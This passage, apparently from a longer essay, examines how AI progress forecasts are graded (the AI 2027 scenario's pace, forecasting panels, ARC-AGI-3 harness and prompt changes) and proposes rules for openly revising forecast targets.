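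Four months of slow growth is weak evidence of a ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how official forecasts predicted year after year that solar power growth was about to level off, while it continued. Naam's comparison better supports the narrower claim that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of research tasks that companies can hand over to AI without supervision.

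### Grading AI 2027 by its pace

Naam also compares the data with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress through 2027 published in April 2025, and finds that the scenario overestimated task lengths more than a hundredfold. But Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that actual progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. They later raised the figure to 75%, and then to a range of 70 to 90%.

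Pace in this sense compares two lengths of time:

pace = months the scenario took to reach a level / months reality took to reach it

For example, the scenario had a leading company valued at $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, so progress on this measure was about one third as fast as in the scenario.

Dividing the number of months from publication to each predicted event by the pace of progress, relative to the scenario, gives a new forecast. The scenario's takeoff, from full automation of coding to superintelligence, ran through 2027, or from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029. At 70 to 90%, it would begin between March and October 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in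 computing power and staff to slow, so they adjusted the takeoff to run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The single figure depends on several choices:

- **Weights.** Averaging by category gave 58–66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of those predictions concerned computing power, which Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't want to dominate the result.
- **Starting value.** On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, the scenario predicted 85% by mid-2025 and the best score was 74.5%. Lifland and Kokotajlo start from 72%, so models made 19% of the predicted gain. A commenter in tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, put the starting score at about 64%, which would make it 50%.
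- **Revised estimates.** The scenario did badly on how much AI speeds up software research. The AI Futures Project, which published it, explains that a later study made its estimate for early 2025 look too high. By late 2025 the speed-up had only reached the level they had originally assumed at the start. Much of the low grade therefore reflects a mistaken starting point.
- **The path itself.** The 80% time horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the published chart, but the chart contained an error. Compared with a central path from the model behind it, the pace was 1.04.

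Other graders can use a different unit. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written around the start of October 2025, judged reality to be roughly one month behind. One month behind after six months is a pace of 83%, so that judgment is closer to 65% than it sounds.

When a scenario predicts shrinking doubling times, the percentage doesn't show whether actual doubling times are shrinking too. Suppose a scenario's first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 20% less time than the last, but the measure actually doubles every eight months. In the scenario, the measure would become infinite after 30 months.

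| Months since the start | Actual doublings | Months the scenario needed | Pace | Implied date of runaway growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 6 | 75% | Month 40 |
| 24 | 3 | 14.6 | 61% | Month 49 |
| 40 | 5 | 20.2 | 50% | Month 59 |

By month 40, the measure has grown 32-fold and is still doubling every eight months, but a planner who trusted the first pace reading of 75% would have expected runaway growth that month. The steady fall in pace is the sign that the doubling time isn't shrinking, so a grader should publish the pace at each check as well as the latest average.

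If real progress follows the scenario's curve at a constant 75% of its pace, the gap in task length keeps growing. Task length in the scenario is 1.6 times as long as in reality after one year and 8.6 times as long after two. A modest gap in pace can therefore produce a large gap in task length, which may account for part of the difference between Naam's grade and the authors'.

The scenario can be too slow on one measure and too fast on another. In it, AI speeds up software research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026, and thezvi considers METR's finding at Anthropic several months ahead of that timeline. This doesn't contradict Naam's claim about task length, because METR measured the overall pace of improvement.

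These grades don't show whether the gap is surprising, because a single scenario has no error range. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. If *AI 2027* had included ranges for its main measures, readers could tell whether 65% was an ordinary miss or a serious one.

### How forecasting panels fared

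Panels often do better at this, because each participant gives a probability for an event with a fixed definition. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records on other questions) gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. One result isn't enough to discredit either group, but the experts gave it nearly four times as much probability.

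Forecasts for AI in 2025 were too high on some measures and too low on others. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that survey respondents predicted a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the best score was 81%. The respondents also underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* suggests that forecasters as a group shouldn't change their views much after overshooting on benchmarks, but that individuals may need to, since people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to make more aggressive benchmark forecasts.

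Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has a long-running question on general AI that requires one system to pass a demanding Turing test, assemble a model car and do well on exams and programming. In 2020 the forecasters' median date was about 50 years away. By early 2025, according to Benjamin Todd, it was 2031. The criteria had stayed much the same, so most of that change was in the forecasters' expectations. But a system could do nearly all office work and still fail these criteria because it couldn't assemble the car.

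People can interpret even a carefully defined milestone differently. For METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely a threefold acceleration was. This meant effective compute growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median forecast was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%, but METR saw signs that some participants had interpreted the concepts differently. With so few people, the figures are only suggestive, and the question may not resolve until the end of 2028.

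### When the test changes

Astra's 62.7% would have met the ARC-AGI-3 target, but only because the target didn't specify an effort level. ARC Prize had tested Claude Opus 5 on these games only at High effort, and Astra's score at its own High setting was 54.8%, which would have missed the target. Even this comparison is inexact, because two companies' High settings may not involve the same amount of reasoning. A cost limit would also have mattered, since every Astra run cost more than $17,000 and ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* had mentioned a testing limit of $10,000 in June.

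The harness, or software around the model, had an even larger effect. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses long conversations. Astra scored 99.9% with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both models, the increase was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

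OpenAI made a reasonable case for the new harness in July. It argued that the old conditions made its models forget their plans after every move, and that it sells them with better memory. A target for what customers can do should use the product's normal settings, while a target that compares models should use the same harness for all of them. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that ARC Prize now reports both results with labels.

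Smaller changes to a test are easier to miss. In June, ARC Prize rewrote its default prompt to invite models to carry information forward. It didn't retest the six earlier models because that would have cost an estimated $40,000. Part of the rise in scores from spring to summer may therefore come from the new prompt.

Corrections can also reverse a judgment about whether a target was met. If someone had set a target of a three-hour horizon by August 2025, GPT-5 would have missed it on METR's original tasks, at 2 hours 17 minutes, but met it on the expanded set, at 3 hours 34 minutes. Companies can also change their published figures within a day. According to TNW, Fortune found that OpenAI altered five results after publishing its Astra announcement. The hallucination rate listed for Astra went from 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2%.

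Asking for new evidence isn't always moving the goalposts. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a top score wouldn't prove general intelligence, so it was consistent when it declined to make that claim for Astra. Critics would have moved the goalposts if they had accepted 60% as proof in March and then asked for a harder test in September. ARC Prize also acknowledged that one of its expectations was wrong. Before the launch, it had expected models to need more actions than people to solve a game, but with the adapter, Astra used fewer than the median person on 96% of levels.

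### Revising a target openly

Tests have errors and forecasts turn out to be wrong, so a target that nobody may ever change will eventually become useless. The following rules make it harder to hide a missed target by changing it and calling the change a correction.

1. **Say in advance what permits a revision.** Good reasons include a proven fault in the test, scores at its ceiling, or two readings in a row outside the band. A single missed checkpoint isn't enough.

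2. **Score the old target before announcing the new one.** Record whether progress met it under the original test and conditions, even if those now look foolish. The authors of *AI 2027* did something similar when they published both 0.66 and 1.04.

3. **Publish the old figure, the new figure and the reason together.** Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI suggests a norm of this kind for companies that revise published results, according to TNW. The notice should also give the date of the change.

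4. **Retest several old models on the new version.** One isn't enough to convert a target. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, OpenAI's settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 38.3%. The same shift in log odds would turn Astra's 62.7% into 87%, but at the same effort it scored 98.6% with the adapter. The public games differ from the ones in the official score, which may explain some of the error. If a full retest costs too much, three models spread across the range would show whether one conversion fits them all.

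5. **Limit how much of the gain a new path can postpone.** A rule might require at least 40% of the total by the halfway point unless an outside reviewer accepts a reason for less. California's schedule, at 25%, would have needed that approval.

6. **Keep every earlier path on the chart.** Honest corrections should sometimes make a target harder. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, five in a row that made it easier would happen by chance only about 3% of the time.
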